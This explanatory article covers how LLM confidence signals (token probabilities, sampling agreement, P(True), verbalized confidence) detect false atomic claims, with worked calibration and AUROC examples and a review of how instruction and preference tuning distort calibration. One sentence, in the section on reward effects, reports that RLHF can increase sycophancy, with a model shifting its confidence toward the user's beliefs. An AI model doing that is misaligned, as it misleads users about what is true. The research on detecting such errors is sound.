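# How model size and preference tuning change which confidence signals detect false claims

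## Three ways to score a claim, and how a score is judged

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. Nothing in this process checks facts, so a long answer can read smoothly and still mix true and false statements. Researchers have proposed many scores that rate the statements in an answer without looking them up. This field is called uncertainty quantification or confidence estimation. With a good score, a reader can see which statements to check, or a program can delete the doubtful ones.

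All three kinds of score come from the model's own behaviour. One uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, another compares the answer with further answers to the same prompt, and the third uses the model's response to a question about its own statement. That behaviour changes when developers enlarge a model or train it further, so a score that separates true claims from false ones on one model may do badly on its successor.

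### Splitting a biography into claims

Biographies are the usual test material because they consist mostly of checkable statements. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and prompted three commercial systems with "Tell me a bio of" and the person's name. One of the resulting sentences listed television shows in which the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared: *ASAP* (with the initials spelled out), *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*.

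Annotators divided this sentence into eight statements and checked them against English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported four: that Garcia has been on television, that *ASAP* was one of her shows, that its initials stand for what the sentence says, and that *ASAP* is a television show. It did not support the statements that she appeared in each of the other two titles. Annotators labeled the last two statements, that those titles are television shows, "Irrelevant" because they only matter if she appeared in them.

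Each of the eight is an atomic claim, a self-contained factual statement extracted from a longer answer. Sentences are too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences in this dataset contained 4.4 atomic claims on average, and 40% mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. A biography contained between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the system.

A language model does most of the splitting. Min and colleagues fed the biographies to InstructGPT sentence by sentence, and people then corrected and completed the output, according to *OpenFActScore* (2025). These annotators split the model's claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Later work tends to omit this human correction. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) instructs Llama 2 7B Chat to "Break down the following input into a set of small, independent claims". *Atomic Calibration of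 LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) uses GPT-4o both to split and to check claims, and a manual test on 30 samples found a combined error rate of 6.4% for the two steps. Some apparent errors in confidence scores are therefore errors in splitting or labeling.

In this literature, "true" nearly always means that a chosen source supports the claim. Other sources may support claims that the chosen one does not. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 claims about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three.

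Wikipedia did not support the claim that Ylona Garcia has appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, so a useful signal should give that claim a low score.

### The probabilities of the tokens

A token-probability signal is a score computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens expressing a claim. But the extracted claim is a rewritten sentence, and the model may never have produced those exact words. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) therefore matches each claim to tokens in the original answer and combines those tokens' scores. One token can belong to several claims. In Garcia's biography, for example, the word "appeared" belongs to every claim about a show.

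A standard way to combine them is the mean log-probability. If a claim matches N tokens, and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of them in view of the prompt and all the text before it, the score is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

Suppose the title *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is split into four tokens with probabilities 0.30, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95. Their product is 0.24. The mean of their natural logarithms is −0.35, and exponentiating that mean gives 0.70, the geometric mean of the four probabilities.

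Researchers take the mean because the product shrinks with every added token, which would make long claims look doubtful merely for being long. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that this works in experiments but has little theoretical justification. Averaging can also hide doubt. In the example, all the doubt is in the first token, where the model chose one show over others. The remaining tokens only finish the name, but they raise the average from 0.30 to 0.70. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to combine token scores, including the largest negative log-probability, which would depend only on the 0.30 token here, and the entropy of the whole next-token distribution.

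Whichever average is used, a token's probability reflects the order and wording of facts as well as their truth. The 0.30 may be low because the training text gave the model little evidence linking Garcia to this show. It may also be low because she appeared in many shows and any of them could have come next, or because the title has two spellings. Claim-conditioned probability, a refined token score, is meant to reduce the effect of order and wording.

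### Agreement between repeated answers

A sampling signal doesn't need token probabilities. The program reruns the same prompt with a new random seed and checks whether the claim appears again. Temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the most likely tokens.

*Atomic Calibration* generates 20 additional answers at temperature 1 and has a second language model decide, for each of them, whether it supports the claim. The score is the share that does:

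$$\mathrm{Conf}(c) = \frac{|K_s|}{|K|}$$

Here K is the set of additional answers and K_s is the subset that supports claim c. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, call the same quantity self-consistency. Bouchard and colleagues generalize it by averaging the probability that each answer supports the claim, instead of using yes-or-no verdicts.

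Suppose that 7 of 20 new biographies of Garcia list *Maalaala Mo Kaya* among her shows, one contradicts the claim and 12 don't mention the show. The score is 7/20, or 0.35. But a biography that omits a show has not denied it. *Atomic Calibration* also tests a variant that ignores the answers that omit the show and divides the number of supporting answers by the total that either support or contradict the claim. That gives 7/8, or 0.88. The same 20 answers can therefore give the claim a low or a high score, depending on how omissions are counted. For a birth date, which most biographies mention, the two scores would be much closer.

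Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures instead how widely the answers to one question scatter over different meanings. The program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

In this formula x is the question, c runs over the groups of answers, and p(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in a group. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three different strings, the answers have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, because most of the apparent uncertainty was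 about phrasing.

A biography doesn't answer a single question, and regenerating a sentence about Garcia's career may produce one about her family instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore turn each claim into questions that it would answer. They have the model answer each question three times, compute the entropy over those answers and the original claim, and average over the questions. For Garcia, a question might ask for a show other than *ASAP* in which she appeared. If two of the four answers, counting the original claim, name *Maalaala Mo Kaya* and the other two each name a different show, the groups have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is then 1.04, against a maximum of 1.39 when all four answers differ. This discrete version only counts answers, while the original version also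 weights each answer by its token probabilities and so combines two kinds of signal.

Unlike a confidence score, semantic entropy is higher for more doubtful claims. It also depends on which answers are grouped together. Farquhar and colleagues show a case in which "1998" and "1 October 1998" landed in separate groups, so an acceptable answer was scored as uncertain. All sampling signals have a more basic limit, because they measure only how consistently a model repeats the same content. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it as consistently as a fact.

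### Asking the model

The third route is to present the claim to the model and request a verdict. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this for short answers. Their prompt repeats the question, adds the model's own proposed answer, asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and breaks off just before the letter. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the option "True" at that point. For an atomic claim there need be no original question, and a prompt along the lines of *Atomic Calibration* reads, in shortened wording:

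> Judge from what you know whether this statement is true. Answer with one word, True or False.
> Statement: Ylona Garcia has appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*.
> True or False:

If the next token is "True" with probability 0.62, then P(True) is 0.62.

P(True) is the probability of a token, but it is a form of self-judgment rather than a token-probability signal. Token-probability signals use the tokens that express the claim, such as the first token of the show's title, and their values depend on what else could have appeared there. P(True) uses a token that expresses a verdict on the claim. The prompt already states the claim, so other shows and other spellings no longer compete with it. Both kinds of signal require access to the model's probabilities, and training that distorts the probabilities of answer tokens can also distort P(True).

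Verbalized confidence avoids that channel. The model writes its confidence as a number or a phrase, and the program reads the text. Again in shortened wording:

> How confident are you that this statement is true? Give a number from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (complete confidence) and nothing else.
> Statement: Ylona Garcia has appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*.
> Confidence:

An answer of 8 counts as 0.8. The method works on any system that returns text, including commercial ones that don't expose their probabilities. But it allows only eleven possible scores for the 30 or so claims in a biography, so many claims will tie.

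The name P(True) covers several procedures. Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. Farquhar and colleagues use that kind of prompt as a baseline and add up to 20 solved examples. The sampled answers let the model see whether its answers agree, so its verdict is no longer pure self-judgment. Adding solved examples also requires someone to label them.

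### Training stages and model size

All of these signals can be computed at any stage of a model's training, though a model that has not learned to follow instructions may need a few worked examples in the prompt to give a usable verdict.

The first stage produces a base model, trained only to predict the next token of text. The probability it assigns to a token estimates how often that token would come next in text of this kind. The second stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. This is still next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more uniform body of text.

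Preference tuning trains a language model to produce answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Neither method requires a token's probability to match how often that token would follow in ordinary text, or how often it would be right. Reasoning training, if included, usually comes last. The model writes out a long chain of steps, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the final answer is correct.

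"Instruct" or "Chat" in a released model's name indicates that the model was tuned after the base stage, but not what kind of tuning it received or how much. A comparison between a base model and its chat version may therefore measure two or three changes at once.

"Larger" means having more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and size can only be compared reliably within one model family. Kadavath and colleagues trained models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters with the same setup on the same amount of text, so little besides size differs. *Atomic Calibration* compares released models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2 with 7, 57 and 72 billion, and Mistral 7B and 8x7B. Parameter count is a less reliable guide for these models because Mistral 8x7B and the 57-billion-parameter Qwen2 use only part of their parameters for any given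 token, and developers do not always tune every size in a family the same way. Comparing two generations of a commercial product does not isolate the effect of size.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of claims that are true: of all claims scored 0.8, 80% should hold. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the claims into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the mean score and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps according to how many claims each bin holds:

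$$ECE = \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(i)\,|o_i - e_i|$$

K is the number of bins, P(i) is the fraction of all claims in bin i, o_i is the fraction of those claims that are true, and e_i is their mean score. An ECE of zero is best. The result depends on choices that vary between papers. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while others divide the scale into equal intervals. On multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues count only the option the model gave the highest probability. ECE can also change just because a larger share of the claims is true.

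AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well scores rank true claims above false ones, and depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores give about 0.5.

The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the mean squared distance between each score and the outcome:

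$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Here n is the number of claims, ŷ_i is the score of claim i, and y_i is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower result is better, and scoring every claim 0.5 gives 0.25.

Four claims are enough to see how the measures come apart.

| Claim | Truth | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| B | true | 0.60 | 0.95 |
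| C | false | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| D | false | 0.30 | 0.90 |

There are four ways to pair a true claim (A or B) with a false one (C or D). In the first set of scores, A scores higher than both C and D, while B scores higher than D but lower than C. The true claim scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. The second set raises every score but keeps the order A, C, B, D, so AUROC is still 0.75.

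Calibration has meanwhile become much worse. Half of the claims are true both times, but the mean score rises from 0.60 to 0.95. With all four claims in a single bin, ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.45. With one claim per bin, it would rise from 0.40 to 0.48, so binning matters a lot when there are few claims. The Brier score rises from 0.195 to 0.438, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

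The usefulness of the second set of scores depends on how they are used. Someone who sees "97%" beside claim C and believes it will be misled. A program that flags every claim scoring below 0.65 would flag the false claim D and the true claim B under the first set, but nothing under the second. A program that removes the lowest-scoring quarter of claims works equally well with either set. Anyone with a set of labelled claims can also map the inflated scores back to calibrated ones, but a mapping that keeps higher scores higher cannot repair a bad ranking. Scores can also be calibrated without separating true claims from false ones. Giving each of the four claims a score of 0.5 would produce an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Inflating the scores until all four round to 1.00 would also lose the ranking, because the claims would tie.

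Many of the apparent conflicts between studies arise because they use different measures. One study can report that tuning ruined a model's confidence scores while another reports that the same scores still pick out errors, and both can be right if the first measured ECE and the second AUROC. Jiang and colleagues explain that they use ranking measures because they want to remove false claims, and calibration matters little for that. *Atomic Calibration* mainly uses ECE and the Brier score but also reports AUROC. Even two AUROC values may reflect different abilities. If a study pools claims about famous and obscure people, a score can get a high AUROC by telling the famous from the obscure, even if it can't find the one false claim in a single biography.

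### Why multiple-choice results may not carry over

Much of the evidence on calibration comes from multiple-choice tests, where the prompt lists lettered options and the score is the probability the model assigns to a letter. Kadavath and colleagues explain that this format is favourable because each option is a single token and all the options appear before the model answers, so it only has to divide its probability among a few candidates. In free text, the probability of one correct answer is spread over all its wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

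An atomic claim lacks these advantages. *Maalaala Mo Kaya* has no listed alternatives, the title spans several tokens, and the model produced it after writing the rest of the biography, including the errors. Good calibration of letter probabilities therefore doesn't establish anything about the mean log-probability of a claim's tokens, and even if tuning ruins the letter probabilities, the token probabilities may still rank claims as well as before. Results for letter probabilities apply most directly to P(True), which turns a claim back into a question with two visible options. They may still not carry over fully, because a person usually writes the wrong options on a test, while the model writes the claims in a biography itself. If it gave a false statement enough probability to write it, it may also tend to rate that statement as true.

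## How preference tuning changes a model's answer probabilities

### Why next-token training favours calibration

A base model learns by lowering its cross-entropy loss. The loss for each token of the training text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. The sum of these losses over an answer's tokens is −log of the probability of the whole answer.

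Systematic errors in confidence raise a model's loss unnecessarily. If a model's leading answer is right on only 60% of the questions where it gives that answer a 70% probability, the split between the leading answer and all the others contributes 0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3) = 0.696 to the average loss on those questions. Lowering the leading answer to 60% and scaling up the others in proportion reduces this to 0.673, without the model having to learn any new facts. An underconfident model's loss can be reduced in a similar way by raising the probability of its leading answer.

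Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make this point more generally in *Know When You're Wrong*. The expected loss equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the data's distribution and the model's, plus a constant. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. A model that minimized this loss would therefore reproduce the frequencies in its data exactly. No real model does this, but calibration requires much less than a perfect match.

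### From strings to meanings

The loss applies to strings of tokens, but a reader cares whether the answer is right, however it is worded. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models should still be calibrated at the level of meaning. Their argument combines two theorems with an assumption that nobody has proved for language models.

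The method first groups answers with the same meaning into one class, as semantic entropy does with "Paris" and "It's Paris", but its score is the probability of the largest class. The model is calibrated in this sense if the score matches how often that class is right, for example 70% of the time among questions where the score is 0.7.

Next comes a family of corrections. Each one raises or lowers all the strings in the largest class by a common factor that depends only on how confident the model was:

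$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c_x)\,\mathbf{1}[z \in \text{largest class}]}$$

Here z is an answer string, x is the question, c_x is the probability of the largest class, and τ is any function that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. The bracketed term is 1 for strings in the largest class and 0 for the rest. Setting τ(0.7) to −0.44 lowers the largest class's probability from 70% to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal if no correction in the family lowers its average loss.

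They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal in this sense. The theorem holds for every model, every way of grouping answers and every distribution of questions, and a second version covers models that are nearly calibrated. The equivalence holds because, as τ moves away from zero at one confidence level, the loss on questions at that level initially changes at a rate equal to confidence minus accuracy, which is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 in the example. If that rate is zero at every level, no correction lowers the loss, because the loss is convex in τ.

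This equivalence doesn't show that real models satisfy either side of it. To argue that they do, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that pretraining makes every improvement the model could easily learn. In partial support, they cite an earlier theorem that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks leaves none of those corrections worth making. They also note that developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of image classifiers often train past that point to gain accuracy, and some of those classifiers are badly overconfident.

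The remaining question is when the corrections are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before it has settled on a wording. The right adjustment multiplies each candidate token's probability by 1 − g + e^τ g and then rescales, where g is the chance that an answer continuing with this token ends up in the largest class. With τ at −0.44, the factor before rescaling is 0.64 for a token that always leads to "Paris", 1 for a token that never does, and 0.82 for an opening such as "The" that leads there half the time. The second theorem shows that a small circuit can compute the corrected probabilities if it has these chances as inputs, so the correction is easy to represent, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find it.

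The practical condition is therefore that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it cannot identify the correct one. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on five base models from the Qwen2.5 family. For each model, they trained a small add-on network, called a LoRA adapter, to output the distribution of final answers the model would give to grade-school math problems. Where the adapter succeeded, the underlying model was well calibrated. Most of the failures came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the test gives more evidence about the gap between direct and reasoned answers than about differences among direct ones.

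The theory requires questions that resemble the training text, so the authors would expect miscalibration on a test built from common human misconceptions. It also requires the cross-entropy loss, which instruction tuning uses, though on a different body of text. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, but it doesn't rule it out.

### What a reward does to the probabilities

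RLHF usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In this formula π is the tuned model, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO comes from the same objective but leaves the reward implicit in the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The exact solution is

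$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 70% and the only alternative 30%, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight is multiplied by e², about 7.39, and rises from 0.70 to 5.17. Dividing by the new total of 5.47 gives a probability of 94.5%. If the second answer earns the higher reward by the same amount, its weight rises from 0.30 to 2.22 and its probability becomes 76%.

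In the first case, tuning sharpens the distribution, and in the second it reorders the answers. If the reference model was calibrated, a leading answer at 70% is right 70% of the time. Sharpening keeps the same answer in the lead, so accuracy stays at 70% while confidence rises to 94.5%. After a reordering, if the reward is unrelated to truth, the new leading answer is right 30% of the time, but the model gives it 76% confidence. If the reward always favors the true answer, the reordering has corrected an error and 76% is too low.

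Rewards based on people's preferences fall somewhere in between. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that RLHF can increase sycophancy, in which a model shifts its confidence toward what the user believes. A reward for agreement reorders answers whenever the user is wrong and the reference model was right.

Like the corrections in the calibration argument, the formula multiplies an answer's probability by an exponential factor and rescales. Pretraining keeps a factor if it lowers the loss on real text, whereas in preference tuning the reward sets the factor. No such correction can lower a calibrated model's loss, so a reward that consistently boosts leading answers can only make the model less calibrated.

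Sharpening can leave the ranking of questions by confidence unchanged. Suppose three questions have leading answers at 60%, 70% and 90%, and the reward favours the leading answer by 1 each time. With β at 0.5, they move to 91.7%, 94.5% and 98.5%. All three are inflated, but their order is the same. If the reward gap on the 60% question is 1.5 instead, perhaps because annotators liked the answer's tone, that answer rises to 96.8% and overtakes the one that started at 70%. Any sharpening harms calibration, and sharpening that varies between questions for reasons unrelated to truth also harms the ranking.

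The size of the effect depends heavily on β. In the 70/30 example, a β of 2 raises the probability of the favoured leading answer from 70% to only 79%, while a β of 0.1 raises it to 99.998%.

### Falling short of the optimum, or overshooting

Real training may not reach this optimum because developers run a limited number of updates, the reward model is an approximation, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model samples. A lightly tuned model may therefore stay close to its reference model.

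DPO can also widen the probability gap between two answers too far. Its loss on a pair of answers is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the slope of this loss, −βσ(−βΔ), is negative for every finite Δ. If every label for a pair favors the same answer, increasing Δ therefore always lowers the loss, whereas if annotators disagree, their opposing labels balance at a finite Δ.

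In their experiment with an already instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, calibration worsened as DPO continued. They trained the model for ten epochs (passes through the preference data) and tested it on 22,267 short factual questions, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. ECE was 0.282 after one epoch, 0.354 after five and 0.410 after ten. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9% over the same period, which can account for only about 5 points of the 13-point rise in ECE. On Qwen3-8B, however, Huang and colleagues saw no runaway growth in the gap between the top two tokens. Two DPO models may therefore differ in calibration because one developer stopped training earlier, or because the starting models responded differently.

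In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe a related excess called preference collapse, in which the tuned model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the share of people who prefer it. Under the usual statistical model of preference data, a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of people choose the higher-reward answer, but the exact optimum in the example above gives that answer a probability of 94.5%. Xiao and colleagues propose that this excess carries over to multiple-choice tests, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

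They measured ECEs between 14.2% and 20.1% on multiple-choice questions for four models tuned with RLHF or DPO. Their plots show overconfidence, which fits this account but would also fit other causes of sharpening. The range doesn't show what tuning typically does, because they chose these four models for their notably poor calibration and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests.

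### Base models and their tuned versions

Nakkiran and colleagues also ran the largest direct comparison, with more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models that had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets contained math problems. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contained factual questions, and SimpleQA's were selected to be hard. Each prompt included five solved examples and instructions to answer with a short phrase, a full sentence or, on the math sets, written reasoning.

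For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Confidence was the share of responses in the largest group, and they counted the question as correct if that group held the right answer. They measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy with a smoothed version of ECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. When 45 of 50 responses from an instruct model agree, the chance that they are right tends to be lower than 90%. The prompts differed slightly, because the instruct models received the examples in their chat format along with explicit formatting instructions. The comparison also doesn't show which stage of tuning caused the change.

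Nakkiran and colleagues compared the Mistral-7B base model with two Zephyr models derived from it, one with instruction tuning only and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This matches what the theory would suggest, because the base and instruction-tuned models learned from a cross-entropy loss and the DPO model did not. The comparison covers only one model family at one size, with one DPO recipe.

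### Which stage does the damage?

In an older paper, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite pattern in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They tuned it on either Alpaca, a set of instruction examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They then applied PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to a model tuned on Alpaca. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers rather than human rankings.

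Instruction tuning made calibration worse in most settings. Updating all the weights on Alpaca hurt it most, and training on OpenAssistant hurt it less. Calibration error generally grew over three epochs of training. On multiple-choice questions, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, but its calibration then worsened. The RLHF stage did not significantly increase calibration error, even when it ran for longer.

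Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sources to the diversity of their responses. When mapped by meaning, the Alpaca responses form tight clusters, while the OpenAssistant responses spread more evenly. The researchers did not vary diversity on its own, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Zhu and colleagues' result is compatible with the loss-optimality argument. Cross-entropy training favours calibration only on text like the training text, and only while the loss on fresh examples is still falling. Zhu and colleagues trained repeatedly on a small, uniform set of instructions and then tested on other material. Calibration worsened with each epoch, as one would expect if the model was overfitting that set.

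RLHF may have appeared harmless to calibration because the study applied it with LoRA to save computation. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The study's own instruction-tuning runs had shown that this limits calibration damage. Further epochs with LoRA often changed ECE by only about 0.001, while full training made it visibly worse. The model was also already miscalibrated before RLHF, so it had less calibration to lose.

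The two studies also measured different things. Zhu and colleagues measured the probability of a single predicted token, which was the next token of ordinary text in one task, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage in another, and the letter of a multiple-choice answer in the third. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often whole answers agreed in meaning. Tuning can make a model favour one phrasing, and so raise its token probabilities, without changing how often it gives each answer. A model can also give the same name consistently but have low first-token probabilities, because several different openings lead to that name.

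In a more recent experiment, Xie and colleagues tuned separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. All three methods used the same data from seven benchmark tasks. The confidence score was the probability of the chosen label, or of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer, rescaled so that the probabilities of the permitted options summed to one.

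With the same data, average ECE was 0.034 after SFT, 0.117 after DPO and 0.135 after GRPO, so the training method evidently matters. All three methods improved on the starting model, which had already been through reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 0.163. Xie and colleagues attribute the modest gains from DPO and GRPO to higher accuracy rather than to more honest confidence. AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 with SFT, barely changed with GRPO (0.809) and fell to 0.785 with DPO. The SFT data also included the test tasks and the self-judgment prompt, which favours SFT on the score they measured.

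*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) starts from base models instead and reports a similar contrast. SFT and GRPO both raised accuracy, but GRPO left the models overconfident, while SFT left them much better calibrated, even on data unlike the training set. Neither experiment used ordinary preference data, so the results are less direct evidence about RLHF than about the effect of the training objective.

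| | Nakkiran and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral-7B base | LLaMA-7B base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Training compared | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then PPO with LoRA | SFT, DPO and GRPO on separate copies |
| Confidence score | Share of 50 answers with the most common meaning | Probability of one token | Probability of a label or of "Yes" |
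| Test material | Math and factual questions | Ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages, multiple choice | Seven benchmarks, also used in training |
| Where calibration was worst | After DPO | After SFT, with little change from PPO | In the starting model, then GRPO |

These results do not show how much of the damage in an ordinary chat model comes from instruction tuning. This probably depends on the variety of the instructions, the number of epochs and whether the developer updates all the weights. To find out, researchers would need to train one base model with both full training and LoRA, save a copy after each stage, and measure both token probabilities and sampled meanings on the same questions.

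Nakkiran and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues judged the training stages only by calibration error, so their results don't show which stage harms ranking.

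## Token probabilities before and after tuning

### Three kinds of doubt in one number

Suppose a model has written "Albert Einstein was born in" and gives "1879" a probability of 0.6, "1880" 0.2 and "Ulm" 0.15, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other words. Einstein was born in the city of Ulm, so "Ulm" could also begin a true statement. Its 0.15 reflects the choice between giving a place and giving a year, and only the 0.2 on "1880" reflects doubt about the year.

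A model can also be uncertain about wording. After "She worked as a", it may split its probability between "doctor" and "physician" even if it gives almost no probability to any other profession.

In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish a model's doubt about a fact from its doubt about how to word it or which topic to cover next. They argue that only doubt about the fact should count against a claim.

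The mixture also makes it harder to compare a base model with its tuned version. Tuning makes a model favour one phrasing, and it may also teach the model a standard order for biographies, such as birth date, birthplace and then career. This would raise the scores without raising the model's confidence in the facts, but it could also remove noise from the scores and so improve the ranking of claims.

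### Claim-conditioned probability, step by step

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is meant to isolate the model's uncertainty about the fact from its other uncertainty. It is the probability of the meaning the model generated, given the type of claim, calculated one word at a time.

It starts by listing the ten most probable words at that position, including the one the model wrote. It puts each alternative in place of the original word and passes both versions of the text to a small second model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one statement implies another. If the new version implies the original, the two words count as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative counts as a rival claim of the same type, such as a different birth year. If the NLI model returns "neutral", the alternative belongs to another type of claim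 and drops out. The score of the word is then

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \in M \cup R} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

Here x_j is the word at position j, x_j^k is its k-th alternative and x_{<j} is the text before x_j. M contains the alternatives with the same meaning, including the original word, and R contains the rivals.

In the Einstein sentence, "1879" (probability 0.6) is the only word in M, and "1880" (0.2) is the only rival. "Ulm" is neutral, because Einstein could have been born both in 1879 and in Ulm, so it is left out of the calculation. This raises the score for "1879" from its plain probability of 0.6 to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The probabilities of synonyms are added to the numerator. If "doctor" has a probability of 0.5, "physician" 0.2, "lawyer" 0.1 and the neutral "volunteer" 0.1, the score for "doctor" is (0.5 + 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875.

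The program automatically gives function words such as "in" and "the" a score of 1. It then multiplies the scores of all the words in a claim and subtracts the product from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty.

The method depends on the accuracy of the NLI labels, and it could fail on lists, where several answers can be true at once. Suppose the model gave the opening word of *Maalaala Mo Kaya* a probability of 0.30 and spread the rest over other shows in which Ylona Garcia might have appeared. If the NLI model labels those shows neutral because she could have appeared in more than one, the method ignores them and the word's score rises to 1, whether or not she was ever on *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. Fadeeva and colleagues caution that developers train NLI models for a slightly different purpose.

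The CCP paper tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people. For the English biographies, GPT-4 split the text into atomic claims, and an automatic version of FActScore checked them against Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Model | CCP | Product of token probabilities | Mean log-probability | Highest token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
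| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
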